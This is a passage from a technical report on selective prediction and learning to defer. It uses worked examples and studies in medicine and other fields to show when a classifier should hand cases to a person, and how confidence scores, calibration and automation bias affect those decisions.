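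If $c$, the loss from deferring a case, is below 0.05, both types should go to a person, and if it is above 0.35, the model should keep both. Local information changes the decision only between those values, so a team whose $c$ falls outside them could improve its calibration a great deal without changing any decisions. The saving is largest, at 0.075 per case, when $c$ is 0.20.

Chow's rule also requires scores that are accurate probabilities. The local correction described earlier gave type A a confidence of 0.84, below its accuracy of 0.95. With $c = 0.25$ this does no harm. With $c = 0.10$ the threshold rises to 0.90, so the rule defers both types to a person, for an average loss of 0.10 per case. Deferring only type B would reduce it to 0.075.

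### Why the order of the cases matters

Many teams fix the acceptance rate instead of a cost, for instance because they have a limited number of reviewers. Then only the order of the scores affects which cases are deferred, and a strictly increasing correction doesn't change that order, as in the MedQA example. Isotonic regression can lose information, because its flat steps give the same score to cases that had different ones.

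Temperature scaling can change the order of some cases by confidence when there are more than two options. Suppose the top answer in one case has a confidence of 0.60, with the other 0.40 on a single rival, and the top answer in another case has 0.61, with 0.13 on each of three rivals. At a temperature of 2, their confidences become 0.55 and 0.42, so the order reverses. In practice the benefit is small. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) tested three image networks on photographs in 100 categories. Temperature scaling lowered expected calibration error each time but hardly changed which errors the model accepted. Averaging five separately trained networks helped most, because it reordered the cases.

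A curve of error against acceptance rate shows such differences. Each point gives the share of cases accepted at one threshold and the share of those accepted cases that the model got wrong. With a good score, the error stays low at small acceptance rates and rises only as the model takes on harder cases. All curves for the same model end at its overall error rate, where every case is accepted. Tang and Chen point out that two models can be wrong equally often even though only one of them is useful for choosing cases to re-examine.

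Rabanser and Papernot compare each curve with the one that a perfect order would give, in which every right answer comes before every wrong one. If the model's overall accuracy is $a$, the perfect order gives no errors up to an acceptance rate of $a$, and an error rate of $1 - a/s$ at any higher acceptance rate $s$. For types A and B:

| Acceptance rate | Error, same score for all | Error, type A accepted first | Error, perfect order |
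|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20% | 5% | 0% |
| 75% | 20% | 15% | 0% |
| 90% | 20% | 18.3% | 11.1% |
| 100% | 20% | 20% | 20% |

At an acceptance rate of 50%, the uncorrected score is 20 percentage points worse than the perfect order. Ranking error, which Rabanser and Papernot define as the average accuracy of the best possible selection minus that of the actual one, accounts for 15 of those points (0.95 minus 0.80). A local correction could remove those 15 points, but the other 5 would remain, because knowing that a case is type A doesn't reveal whether it is one of the 5% of type A cases that the model gets wrong.

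A team can check in advance whether reordering cases is worthwhile by training a second model to predict from the input which answers are wrong, then testing whether its predictions beat the original confidence on new cases. Rabanser and Papernot relate this test to multicalibration: if no second model can do better, little ranking error is left. A local correction can also make the order worse, because noise in the local estimates moves cases up or down the ranking too.

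### When the person also makes mistakes

Chow's rule treats $c$ as the same for every case. Learning to defer drops that assumption and models where the person errs as well. Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues (2026), in *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice*, set out the standard version. Each available decision-maker $j$, which may be a model or a person, has a fee $\beta_j$ and an expected loss on each input. The best policy sends an input to

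$$r^*(x) \in \arg\min_j \; \bigl\{ E[\text{loss of } j \mid X = x] + \beta_j \bigr\}.$$

With one model and one person, the system should defer when $1 - \eta(x) > h(x) + \beta$, where $h(x)$ is the person's chance of error and $\beta$ is the penalty for using their time. If $h$ is the same for every $x$, this is Chow's rule with $c = h + \beta$.

People often find the same cases hard as the model does. In a worked example by Montreuil and colleagues, one decision-maker errs on 10% of the cases another gets right and 60% of the cases the other gets wrong. If a person's errors followed the model's at these rates in the A and B example, the person would err on 12.5% of type A cases, 27.5% of type B cases and 20% overall. If their time costs 0.05, the average deferral still costs 0.25, but deferring a type B case costs 0.325. Deferring type B therefore lowers the cost per case from 0.20 to 0.1875,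 rather than to the 0.15 expected under Chow's rule. If their time cost 0.10, deferring a type B case would cost 0.375, more than the 0.35 for accepting the model's answer, but Chow's rule would still defer it if it used the average deferral cost of 0.30.

The usual way to learn such a policy is to train a network that gives each decision-maker a score, with larger weights for lower-cost choices. The network is trained on a substitute loss because it cannot learn directly from an all-or-nothing choice. Montreuil and colleagues prove that if the average substitute loss is within $u$ of its minimum, the cost of the decisions is within $2\sqrt{C_0 u}$ of the best possible, where $C_0$ is an upper limit on the cost of a case. The guarantee is loose in practice. With $C_0 = 1$ and $u = 0.01$, it allows an excess cost of 0.2, which equals the cost of accepting every case in the example. Training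 also needs the person's own answers on the training cases, which many organisations don't have.

### Learned deferral compared with uncertainty thresholds

A simpler approach is to estimate the model's uncertainty and defer cases where it exceeds a threshold. Wundram and Baumgartner (2025), in *Is Uncertainty Quantification a Viable Alternative to Learned Deferral?*, compared the two approaches on 101,442 photographs of the back of the eye. The task was to detect glaucoma, a disease that damages the optic nerve. About 3% of the images showed glaucoma. All methods used the same type of image network.

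Two methods learned to defer. One trained the classifier and the deferral option together, and the other trained a small deferral network on the outputs of several classifiers. Five other methods used uncertainty. One used how close the model's probability was to 0.5, one used the disagreement among ten separately trained networks, and three used different ways of drawing ten variants of a single network. Wundram and Baumgartner judged each method by its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on glaucoma images and on healthy ones) on the images it kept. If a method defers the right images, its balanced accuracy should rise as it defers more of them.

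Both learned methods deferred the right images at low deferral rates, but one deteriorated at a rate of about 15% and the other at about 40%. Their deferral rates were also hard to control, because each rate required training a new model and small changes in the cost setting changed the rate a lot.

The two-stage method learned a shortcut and deferred mostly images with glaucoma, whether or not it would have classified them correctly. Deferring these images makes some sense, because without deferral the method missed 56% of glaucoma images but misclassified only 2% of healthy ones. But balanced accuracy on the remaining images fell, which suggests that the method was deferring glaucoma images it would have classified correctly and keeping ones it missed.

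Three of the uncertainty methods improved as expected when they deferred more cases: the plain model probability, a Bayesian network and SWAG, which samples network weights around those reached in training. Monte Carlo dropout, which switches off random parts of the network, got steadily worse. Thresholds were hard to set in practice because most uncertainties lay close to zero, so a small change in the threshold sometimes made the deferral rate jump, in some cases to 100%. For the Bayesian network, useful thresholds would have differed only in the fourth or fifth decimal place. On artificially blurred or noisy images, the uncertainty methods again did better overall, but under noise only SWAG and the Bayesian network still behaved as expected.

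These results favour thresholds for this task, but the comparison did not test the main advantage of learning to defer. The training losses used a fixed penalty for deferral and no record of any doctor's answers, so neither learned method could model where doctors err. The study also covers only two learned methods and one dataset.

### Clinical tests from 2026

Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents*, tested deferral on past records of 546 emergency admissions covering 12 diseases. Their system, Decision2Care, orders tests and picks a diagnosis by giving every option a probability at each step. It flagged a case for a clinician when its confidence in the final diagnosis fell below a threshold, set so that the system kept about half the cases.

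| | Cases | Right | Wrong | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kept | 269 | 265 | 4 | 98.5% |
| Sent for review | 277 | 210 | 67 | 75.8% |
| Together | 546 | 475 | 71 | 87.0% |

The score separated reliable from doubtful diagnoses well. It performed about the same as a method that needs more computation, which runs a language-model agent five times and measures how often the diagnoses agree. At the same acceptance rate, that method accepted 9, 5 or 3 wrong diagnoses, depending on the language model. When Bao and colleagues replaced the decisive test results with normal findings, Decision2Care kept only 4.2% of cases. It was right to keep so few, but accuracy among them fell to 84.3%.

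The 98.5% accuracy is an average across diseases with different error rates. Appendicitis made up 130 of the 269 kept cases, and the system diagnosed all 130 correctly. Outside appendicitis, it kept 139 of 398 admissions and misdiagnosed 4 of those 139 (2.9%). All four errors involved the gallbladder, bile ducts or pancreas, and in each case a single imaging report had raised the confidence from below 0.5 to above 0.7.

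It is less clear that review would have improved the diagnoses. Sending 277 cases to clinicians to avoid 67 errors is worthwhile only if each deferral, counting the clinicians' own mistakes, is less than $67/277 \approx 0.24$ times as bad as an error. In an earlier study, four physicians working from the same kind of records misdiagnosed 22.4% of 290 admissions from a benchmark that supplied most of these cases. The deferred cases are probably harder than those. A clinician at the bedside has information that the records lack, but nobody in this study diagnosed the deferred cases, so the benefit of deferring to clinicians is unknown.

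A confidence score can also fail completely. In *Answer or Defer?*, Sabbaghziarani, Ghazvinian and colleagues (2026) asked eight openly available models whether single slices of brain scans showed a tumour or other gross abnormality, and had each model write out its confidence. They used 1,206 slices from patients treated for glioma, a type of brain tumour, and 2,682 from healthy volunteers.

On the patients' slices, no threshold for any model selected a set of answers with an error rate of 5% or less, even when the researchers used the known outcomes to search for one. With an error limit of 10%, Gemma-4-12B could keep 24.4% of slices, and none of the other seven models could keep more than 2.5%.

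The reason is that confidence mostly depended on which answer the model gave. Gemma-4-12B had an average confidence of 0.969 when it correctly reported an abnormality and 0.970 when it did so wrongly. For "no" answers the average was 0.905 whether they were right or wrong. Sabbaghziarani and colleagues separate this effect with an identity. If $q$ is the share of "yes" answers, $\mu$ the average confidence and $a$ the accuracy for each answer, then

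$$\mathrm{Cov}(f, Y) = q(1-q)(\mu_{\text{yes}} - \mu_{\text{no}})(a_{\text{yes}} - a_{\text{no}}) + \text{(average covariance within each answer)}.$$

For Gemma-4-12B, $\mu_{\text{yes}} - \mu_{\text{no}}$ is about 0.065. Among patients, 83% of its "yes" answers and about 44% of its "no" answers were right, so the first term was positive and confidence appears informative. Among healthy volunteers, every "yes" was wrong and every "no" was right, so the first term was negative, and the correlation between confidence and correctness was −0.82. At an error limit of 20%, accepting every "yes" regardless of confidence kept 51.9% of the patients' slices, while the best confidence threshold kept 48.3%.

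Qwen3.6-27B found nearly twice as large a share of the largest lesions as of the smallest, but its average confidence only moved from 0.95 to 0.96. A local estimate could lower the confidence for slices with small lesions if the model's internal representation distinguished them from slices with none. But if the representation doesn't capture a small lesion, the slice's neighbours will be healthy-looking slices on which "no" was usually right, so the local estimate would stay high.

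The labels behind the 5% result come from detailed tumour outlines based on several kinds of scan, so some marked tissue may be invisible on the single slice a model saw. A check on four models, using only large lesions and slices well away from any lesion, gave the same result. The test covers only the confidence that models wrote out. Other studies have found the probabilities that models compute internally more useful.

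### Confident-case triage in mammography

*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports on 461,818 women screened for breast cancer at 12 sites in Germany between July 2021 and February 2023. Two of the 119 participating radiologists read each examination. An AI system tagged examinations as "normal" if it rated them highly unsuspicious, and left the rest untagged. If a radiologist found nothing in an examination that the system rated highly suspicious, the system showed an alert prompting them to look again.

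The system tagged 56.7% of examinations as normal. Radiologists still read these examinations, with the tag as added information, so the system made no decision alone. When at least one radiologist used the AI viewer, screening found an estimated 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 without it. The rate of women called back for more tests was about the same, at 37.4 per 1,000 with the viewer and 38.3 without it.

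Most of that gain probably came from the alerts. After accepting an alert, radiologists found 204 cancers among 260,739 women, or 0.8 per 1,000, although a second reader might have caught some of them anyway. The "normal" tag mainly saved time. Radiologists spent an average of 39 seconds on tagged examinations and 67 seconds on the others.

Full automation could miss cancers that radiologists now find among examinations tagged "normal". In the AI group, radiologists called back 1,905 of the 154,891 women whose examinations had this tag and found 20 cancers, or about 1 in 7,700 examinations. That is roughly 95 recalls per cancer found, compared with 7 in the AI group as a whole. By Chow's rule, leaving these examinations to the system makes sense only if the burden of reading one exceeds 1/7,700 of the harm of missing a cancer. Eisemann and colleagues modelled this policy and estimated that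 screening would still find 16.7% more cancers than without AI, with 15% fewer recalls.

That estimate comes from a model, not a randomized trial. The radiologists chose for each examination whether to use the AI viewer, and they used it more often for examinations tagged as normal. Eisemann and colleagues adjusted for this choice. The figure of 1 in 7,700 also counts only cancers that the radiologists found, so the true rate among tagged examinations could be higher.

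### When there are too few reviewers

Chow's rule assumes that a person is always available to review a case at a penalty of $c$, but a fraud team or a radiology department can review only a limited number of cases a day. Suppose reviewers have time for 250 of the 1,000 cases in the A and B example and always decide correctly. If they review only type B cases, they remove about 88 of the 200 errors. The uncorrected score is no different for the two types, so using it to choose cases would do no better than choosing at random, which removes about 50.

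If reviewers also make mistakes, they should get the cases where they improve most on the model, which aren't always the cases where the model is least confident. In the learning-to-defer example, deferring to a person lowers the chance of error by 0.075 on type B cases but raises it by the same amount on type A cases. It would be better to leave spare reviewing time unused than to fill it with type A cases.

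A fixed threshold doesn't guarantee a fixed workload. When Google's mammography system ran in a trial at 12 National Health Service sites, the data had shifted and the threshold needed resetting, according to *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*. A team that works through daily batches can control its workload by ranking each batch and reviewing as many cases as it has time for. If cases need an immediate decision, the team has to set the threshold from past data and adjust it as the queue grows or shrinks.

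### Using a lower bound instead of the estimate

A local estimate of 0.85 means little if it rests on a handful of labelled cases. One remedy is to accept a case only if a lower bound on its accuracy clears the threshold. The variance bound from the previous section offers a simple version. With neighbourhood mass $m(x)$, the standard deviation is at most $1/(2\sqrt{m(x)})$, so subtracting two of them gives the rule

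$$f(x) + \hat\delta(x) - \frac{1}{\sqrt{m(x)}} \ge 1 - c.$$

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar use the variance bound to explain why averaging reduces noise, not to decide which cases to accept, so the following calculation is only an illustration. With a threshold of 0.75, an estimate of 0.85 would need a mass of at least 100, and an estimate of 0.95 would need at least 25. An input with almost no labelled cases nearby would always go to a person.

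Suppose a kind of case has 20 labelled examples, all equally similar to the new input, and the true accuracy is either 70% or 90%. With a threshold of 0.75, the new case should be deferred if the true accuracy is 70% and accepted if it is 90%.

| Rule | Right answers needed out of 20 | Chance of accepting at 70% accuracy | Chance of accepting at 90% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate itself | 15 | 42% | 99% |
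| Exact 95% lower bound | 19 | 0.8% | 39% |
| Bound from the formula above | 20 | 0.1% | 12% |

Using the estimate alone means accepting far too many bad kinds of case, because a lucky run of labels is enough to pass. But the lower bounds can still do worse overall, because wrongly deferring can add more loss than wrongly accepting. With $c = 0.25$, wrongly accepting at 70% accuracy adds a loss of 0.05 per case, while wrongly deferring at 90% adds 0.15. If both kinds are equally common, the average added loss per case is about 0.011 with the estimate and about 0.046 with the exact lower bound.

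The balance changes when errors are much worse than deferrals. With $c = 0.01$, accepting a kind of case with 90% accuracy loses 0.09 per case, while deferring one with 99.9% accuracy loses 0.009. Twenty labels are too few to distinguish the two kinds reliably, since the less accurate one has a 12% chance of a perfect record. Lower bounds therefore suit high-stakes uses and organisations that must keep errors under a fixed limit. When the losses are moderate and well known, it is usually better to pull uncertain estimates towards the overall accuracy and then apply Chow's rule.

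A lower bound also sends rare kinds of case to reviewers more often, because those cases have fewer labels, and this can mean longer waits for the people affected. Like the variance bound it comes from, it does not protect against a neighbourhood that mixes unlike cases.

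## What people do with deferred cases

The deferral calculations above assumed that a person has a fixed chance of error on each kind of case. Researchers usually estimate that chance from old records. They take the answers people gave on their own and the model's answers to the same cases, then use the deferral rule to choose between them. The resulting accuracy is realistic only if a person who knows that the model has abstained decides as they would without a model.

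Withholding doubtful answers is attractive because people often follow wrong ones (automation bias). In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), a randomised study of pathologists, the displayed prediction was wrong in 120 of 5,264 AI-assisted readings, and the final diagnosis matched the wrong prediction in 93 of them. Some of the pathologists would probably have made the same mistake unaided. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) measures the bias more cleanly by counting only cases where a pathologist's own assessment had been correct. Wrong advice overturned such assessments at a rate of 7%.

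### A test with 259 clinicians

*Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested the assumption on 259 clinicians from nine US states. The study used write-ups of 45 real cases of acute respiratory failure, which is commonly caused by pneumonia, heart failure or COPD (a chronic lung disease). A patient can have any combination of these or none, and each condition has its own standard treatment, so every case calls for three separate decisions.

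Each clinician worked through nine cases, the first three without AI and the other six with a model's scores from 0 to 100 for the three diseases. Of the clinicians, 125 saw every score, while 134 sometimes saw the message "the model defers to you" instead of a score.

Jabbour and colleagues used the known diagnoses to choose which scores to withhold. Of the 135 predictions, they withheld 28, of which about 10% were right, and showed the other 107, of which 91% were right. No real confidence score is likely to separate right from wrong answers this well, so the study tests people's reactions to deferral under nearly ideal conditions. Clinicians in the deferral group had to confirm that the model "may or may not believe the patient has the condition" when it defers, and that they should make their own assessment.

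For the 28 mostly wrong predictions, the results were:

| | No AI | Predictions shown | Predictions withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment accuracy | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments given | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Diagnostic accuracy | 63% | 53% | 62% |
| Diseases missed | 39% | 44% | 46% |
| Diseases wrongly diagnosed | 28% | 44% | 21% |

Withholding the predictions recovered 5 of the 12 points of treatment accuracy that clinicians lost when they saw them. The remaining difference from the 62% baseline was not statistically significant. Unneeded treatments returned to their baseline rate, but missed treatments stayed 11 points above theirs, a significant increase. Missed treatments were just as common when clinicians saw the wrong predictions, so deferral did no worse on this measure than showing every prediction. But it did worse than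 having no model, a result that a simulation would have excluded by assuming that clinicians decide deferred cases as well as they would without one.

The evidence for extra missed treatments is moderate. Jabbour and colleagues preregistered diagnostic accuracy as their main outcome, and it recovered almost completely. The rise in missed diseases from 39% to 46% was not significant. The cases without AI always came first, and no group did all nine cases without AI, so the comparison with the baseline isn't randomised. General tiredness is unlikely to explain the extra missed treatments, because treatment accuracy on the other 107 predictions rose from 76% without AI to 83% in the deferral group. The study was an online survey, so no patient's health was at stake.

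In an exploratory analysis, Jabbour and colleagues split the clinicians by whether they had used a clinical decision support tool before. Under deferral, missed treatments rose from 30% to 43% among the 181 who had not, but only from 35% to 37% among the 78 who had. This is weak evidence that experience solves the problem, because only 37 of the experienced clinicians were in the deferral group and the researchers didn't test the difference for significance. The experienced clinicians were also older, more often male, and more often physicians rather than nurse practitioners or physician assistants. Profession alone can't explain the difference, since missed treatments rose from 32% to 43% among physicians as a whole, but age or some unmeasured trait might.

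### Why clinicians might miss more

Jabbour and colleagues suggest one possible explanation, that clinicians interpret a withheld AI score as "no disease". The pattern of errors partly supports this. When a patient has pneumonia, a wrong score is a low one, and hiding it didn't change the number of missed treatments, as we would expect if clinicians assumed the score was low. When a patient doesn't have pneumonia, a wrong score is a high one, and hiding it removed the extra treatments. But if clinicians took a withheld score as a "no", they should also have given fewer unneeded treatments than they did without AI. They wrongly diagnosed disease less often (21% against 28%), but gave about as many unneeded treatments.

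People behave similarly with older automated systems. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), people in aviation and monitoring tasks sometimes overlook problems that these systems fail to flag.

The other explanation is that clinicians focus on the remaining scores. A clinician who sees a high score for heart failure and no score for pneumonia may treat the heart failure and stop looking. The study can't separate the two explanations, but withholding all three scores for some patients could. If missed treatments stayed high for those patients, attention to the remaining scores could not be the whole cause.

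### A task where deferral helped

In *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021) found that a deferral notice improved people's decisions. They asked 198 people recruited online whether photographs from automatic cameras in the Serengeti contained an animal. The model had deferred on all 80 photographs, which were chosen so that its prediction was right for half of them. Each participant saw 20 photographs with no message, 20 with a notice that the model had deferred, 20 with the model's prediction, and 20 with both.

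Accuracy was 58.4% with no message and 61.9% with only the deferral notice. Bondi and colleagues suggest that the notice led people to expect a difficult photograph and concentrate harder. Showing the prediction lowered accuracy overall. Compared with no message, it raised accuracy by 5.1 points when the model was right but lowered it by 8.7 points when the model was wrong. People already agreed with most of the model's right answers, so there were fewer cases where seeing a right answer could help than where seeing a wrong one could mislead.

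The two studies differ in ways that could explain the opposite results. Participants in Bondi's study answered one question per photograph, so no other displayed answers could distract them from it. They also had to rate every photograph on a scale from "definitely no animal" to "definitely animal", whereas a clinician could miss a treatment simply by not selecting it. The baselines differ too. Bondi's participants who saw no message still knew that they were working with an AI system and had practised with it, so the study compared two ways of presenting a deferred case rather than comparing deferral with having no model.

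Greater effort alone may not be enough in the clinical task. The clinicians also rated cases as slightly harder under deferral (1.27 on a four-point scale, compared with 1.17 without AI), but they missed more treatments. Bondi and colleagues doubt that their specific results would hold for other datasets, uses or levels of expertise.

### How displayed confidence changes reliance

Many systems show every answer with a confidence score and leave the person to decide how much to trust it. People respond to these scores. In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026) gave 184 people logic puzzles and then advice labelled as high, medium or low confidence. Accuracy rose by 20 percentage points when right advice was labelled high confidence and wrong advice low confidence, but by only 2 points when those labels were reversed.

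Fregosi and colleagues call these two situations "calibrated" and "miscalibrated", but they use the terms differently from this report. Even a calibrated model is sometimes wrong at high confidence, and they would count each of those errors as miscalibrated. Their result shows that people follow the label even when it leads them to a wrong answer.

People can learn to correct for a misleading confidence score if they get feedback. In *Learning to Trust* (Li and Steyvers, 2026), 200 people each judged 50 times whether an AI system was right, based on its stated confidence, and were told after each judgement whether they were correct. In one group the system was overconfident, and participants' accuracy rose from 55% in the first ten trials to 87% in the last ten, about as high as in the group with an undistorted score. In another group, where higher confidence meant the system was more likely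 to be wrong, accuracy reached only 69%, and 44% of participants never learned the pattern well.

Li and Steyvers describe the learning with a simple model. If $c$ is the displayed confidence and $v$ is how likely the person thinks the system is to be right, then

$$\log\frac{v}{1-v} = b + w\,\log\frac{c}{1-c}$$

Here $b$ is the person's general trust in the system and $w$ is their sensitivity to its confidence. After each trial, both change in proportion to the surprise, the outcome (1 or 0) minus $v$. With two possible answers, this formula has the same form as Platt scaling, so participants in effect learned one correction for all cases.

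A single correction of this kind can't fix local miscalibration. Types A and B have the same confidence but different accuracies, so no choice of $b$ and $w$ is right for both. A person would have to learn a separate correction for each type and recognise which type a case belongs to, and the experiment didn't test whether people can do this. The participants also had no information of their own about the answer, and they got immediate feedback, whereas doctors often get feedback late or never.

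### Why calibrated scores can still prevent the best decisions

Perfect calibration is not always enough when the person does have information of their own. In *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023) assume that a rational person becomes more willing to act as the model's confidence or their own rises. They prove that in some situations nobody who follows this pattern can make the best decisions.

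Suppose a model predicts that a treatment will help each of 400 patients, with a confidence of 0.6 or 0.7. A doctor has already examined them and is either doubtful or convinced. The treatment would help the following numbers:

| Model's confidence | Doctor doubtful | Doctor convinced | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 60 of 100 | 60 of 100 | 60% |
| 0.7 | 40 of 100 | 100 of 100 | 70% |

The model is perfectly calibrated, and the doctor's judgement is also informative, since the treatment helps 80% of patients when the doctor is convinced and 50% when the doctor is doubtful. The best policy is to treat everyone except the doubtful cases where the model's confidence is 0.7, which gives the right decision for 280 patients. But this policy treats doubtful cases at 0.6 and not at 0.7. A doctor who never becomes less willing to treat as the model's confidence rises can make the right decision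 for at most 260 patients.

The remedy is to multicalibrate the score, using the person's own confidence to define the groups. In the example, the four combinations would get scores of 0.6, 0.6, 0.4 and 1.0, and the best policy would be to treat whenever the score exceeds 0.5. The system would have to record the doctor's confidence before showing its own, and it would need enough labelled cases at each level of the doctor's confidence.

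Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez examined real decisions in four tasks, such as identifying cities from photographs and detecting sarcasm. People with AI advice did better than people alone in all four tasks, but they did better than the model alone only in the city task, where the two kinds of confidence conflicted least. The lower conflict may explain that result, but the tasks also differ in many other ways.

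In an experiment described in *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making* (2025), 703 people guessed the colour of a card with help from a perfectly calibrated model. After a poor first guess, people in the groups with less conflict were at least 15 percentage points more likely to switch to the best answer. The experiment varied the conflict by changing which cards people saw, so part of that difference may have another cause. Multicalibrating the scores reduced the largest conflict from 0.20 to 0.12 but improved decisions by only about 2 percentage points.

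### Experts whose accuracy changes

A person's reliability can also change during the day. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms. The radiologists' specificity, the share of healthy cases they correctly cleared, fell from 82.7% in the early morning to 71.7% in the late morning.

Small changes can reverse a deferral decision. In the learning-to-defer example, deferring a type B case was only slightly better than accepting the model's answer. If tiredness raised the person's error rate on those cases from 27.5% to above 30%, accepting the model's answer would become the better choice.

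Mou and colleagues train a deferral system that accounts for time and for whether the person was right on recent deferred cases. They tested it on small photographs with three simulated experts, whose accuracy followed the records of real annotators. The system was 0.9 to 3.3 percentage points more accurate than one that ignored time. Most of the gain came from learning how an expert's accuracy usually changes over a session, since removing all feedback about the expert lowered the system's accuracy by at most 0.36 points. The gains were also clear on chest X-rays, but Mou and colleagues had exaggerated the simulated fatigue there to make differences between methods visible.

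The system can check the person's accuracy only on cases it defers, so if it rarely defers, it can't detect that a tired expert has recovered. Mou and colleagues suggest deferring a case occasionally to find out. Giving the model more cases when people tire also reduces human oversight, and their method doesn't include the option of giving the person a break instead. The experiments depend on the assumption that Jabbour and colleagues tested, because neither the simulated experts nor the annotators reacted to the deferral itself.

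In *Stuck on Suggestions*, time pressure appeared to make errors more severe when wrong advice overturned correct assessments, but it did not make these reversals more common.

### Possible remedies

Training is the obvious response, but a brief explanation isn't enough, since the clinicians in the deferral group had all confirmed what deferral meant before they saw any of the model's scores for patients. *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars* (2022) proposes more thorough training, in which people learn where a model is strong or weak by solving selected examples. The method assumes that people judge a new case by similar examples, so it suits local miscalibration better than a single correction for every score. People would also need to learn how often the disease is present when the model defers. None of these studies tested such training.

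Better wording might also help. A notice could say that the model has no reliable estimate for pneumonia and that the clinician still needs to rule it out. A form could require an explicit yes or no for each deferred disease, so that nobody could skip one by accident. These changes are inexpensive, but their effect on missed treatments is unknown.

Any change to deferral may also affect how people treat the answers they still receive. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) gave 455 people financial decisions with AI advice. For one group, the system withheld its advice on two randomly chosen decisions. Among people who rated themselves as financially skilled, this group accepted 53% of the system's recommendations on later decisions, compared with 38% in the group that always got advice. Among everyone else, the figures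 were 68% and 73%, a difference that could be due to chance. Withholding advice may not explain the whole effect, because on those two decisions the system recommended an alternative good option to the other group, which may have annoyed people who had already chosen well.

An organisation could instead hide the model's abstention and present the case as an ordinary one. In the photograph task, this would have lost the benefit of the notice. In the clinical task, a missing score is visible, so hiding the abstention would mean removing all three scores for that patient. The 28 withheld predictions belonged to 23 patients, who also had 41 predictions that were mostly right. If removing all the scores restored baseline behaviour, clinicians would gain about 7 points of accuracy on the 28 decisions and lose about 7 points on the other 41. That would slightly lower overall accuracy, but it might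 still be worthwhile if missed treatments do much more harm than unneeded ones.

The most dependable remedy is to measure the decisions that people and the model make together. Weighting treatment accuracy in Jabbour and colleagues' study by the 28 and 107 predictions gives a rough overall accuracy of about 73% without AI, 75% with every prediction shown and 77% with deferral. So deferral probably improved overall accuracy despite its effect on the withheld predictions, at least with a nearly ideal choice of what to withhold. A less accurate mechanism would show more wrong predictions and withhold more right ones.

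Such measurements could also determine what to show. *Should I stay or should I show?* (2026) proposes displaying information only when it is expected to reduce the person's chance of error by enough, rather than when the model is confident. In two user studies, this sometimes improved joint performance over letting people choose when to see the information, but the advantage varied by task. The method needs data on how people decide both with and without the display, and collecting enough of it takes many participants. Jabbour and colleagues planned for 250 clinicians to detect a 10-point drop in diagnostic accuracy, so a hospital testing its own system on a few dozen staff could easily miss a smaller but still harmful change.

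## Labelled coverage and how a corrected score can mislead

Measuring how well people and a model decide together gives information only about the kinds of case measured. A local correction likewise has support only within its labelled coverage, where enough similar cases have known outcomes. How many are enough depends on the size of the error one wants to detect. By the variance bound, a neighbourhood mass of about 45 is enough to distinguish a calibration error of 0.15 from zero with a margin of two standard deviations. An error of 0.05 requires a mass of 400 for the same margin.

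A score has false reliability when it looks more dependable than the evidence behind it justifies. For example, a confidence of 0.95 with no relevant labels to support it is falsely reliable, even if it happens to be right. A badly wrong score is less likely to mislead people if it is clearly marked as a guess.

### A number for every input

The kernel estimate produces a correction for any input at all, however far away the labelled cases are. This follows from its formula. The weight on each residual is its similarity to the new input divided by the neighbourhood mass, so the weights always add up to 1:

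$$\sum_i w_i = \sum_i \frac{K_\sigma(x, x_i)}{m(x)} = \frac{m(x)}{m(x)} = 1$$

In the earlier three-question example, the mass was 2 and the estimate was −0.50. If all three similarities were a thousand times smaller, the mass would be only 0.002, but the estimate would still be −0.50.

The correction doesn't shrink to zero at greater distances either. Suppose the two nearest labelled cases are at distances of $5\sigma$ and $6\sigma$. Their similarities are $e^{-25}$ and $e^{-36}$, so the nearer case gets about 60,000 times as much weight, and the estimate is practically that case's residual. If its confidence was 0.80, the correction is +0.20 or −0.80, depending on its outcome.

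In Kobalczyk and van der Schaar's method, an unfamiliar input may not look far from the labelled cases. The method rescales the network's output to length 1, which puts every input on a sphere, at most 2 away from any other. An input directly opposite all 20,000 labelled cases would still have a mass of $20{,}000 \times e^{-4} \approx 366$ with $\sigma = 1$, but practically zero with $\sigma = 0.1$. The method tunes $\sigma$ to the data, so whether unfamiliar inputs can be detected by their low mass depends on the value chosen.

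Training also doesn't push the network to keep unfamiliar inputs apart from labelled ones, because inputs without labels don't enter the loss. The network is meant to ignore differences that don't matter for calibration. In a plot of questions from MMLU-Pro, different subjects lie mixed together within the overconfident and underconfident regions. This mixing helps reveal patterns that cross subjects, but it also means a question from a new subject could land among labelled questions it has little in common with. The method does not check the mass when it corrects a new score.

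### A type with no labels

Suppose the system that handles types A and B also receives type C, which has no labelled cases. The model gives type C cases a confidence of 0.70 but is right on only 40% of them. A deferral is a quarter as bad as an error, so the system accepts cases with confidence of at least 0.75. Without a correction, it correctly defers type C cases.

Now suppose the network places type C among the type A cases. The local estimate there is +0.15, so the corrected confidence is 0.85 and the system accepts type C. The bounded correction, with a scale factor of 1.5, gives 0.77, which is also above the threshold. The model makes 60 errors on 100 such cases, for a total penalty of 60, whereas deferring them all would incur a penalty of 25.

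| | 1,000 cases of types A and B | 100 cases of type C | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected scores | 200 | 25 | 225 |
| Corrected scores | 150 | 60 | 210 |
| Corrected scores, type C always deferred | 150 | 25 | 175 |

On a held-out test with only types A and B, the cost would fall from 200 to 150 and the Brier score from 0.16 to 0.1375. Both results would be correct, but neither would include the loss on type C.

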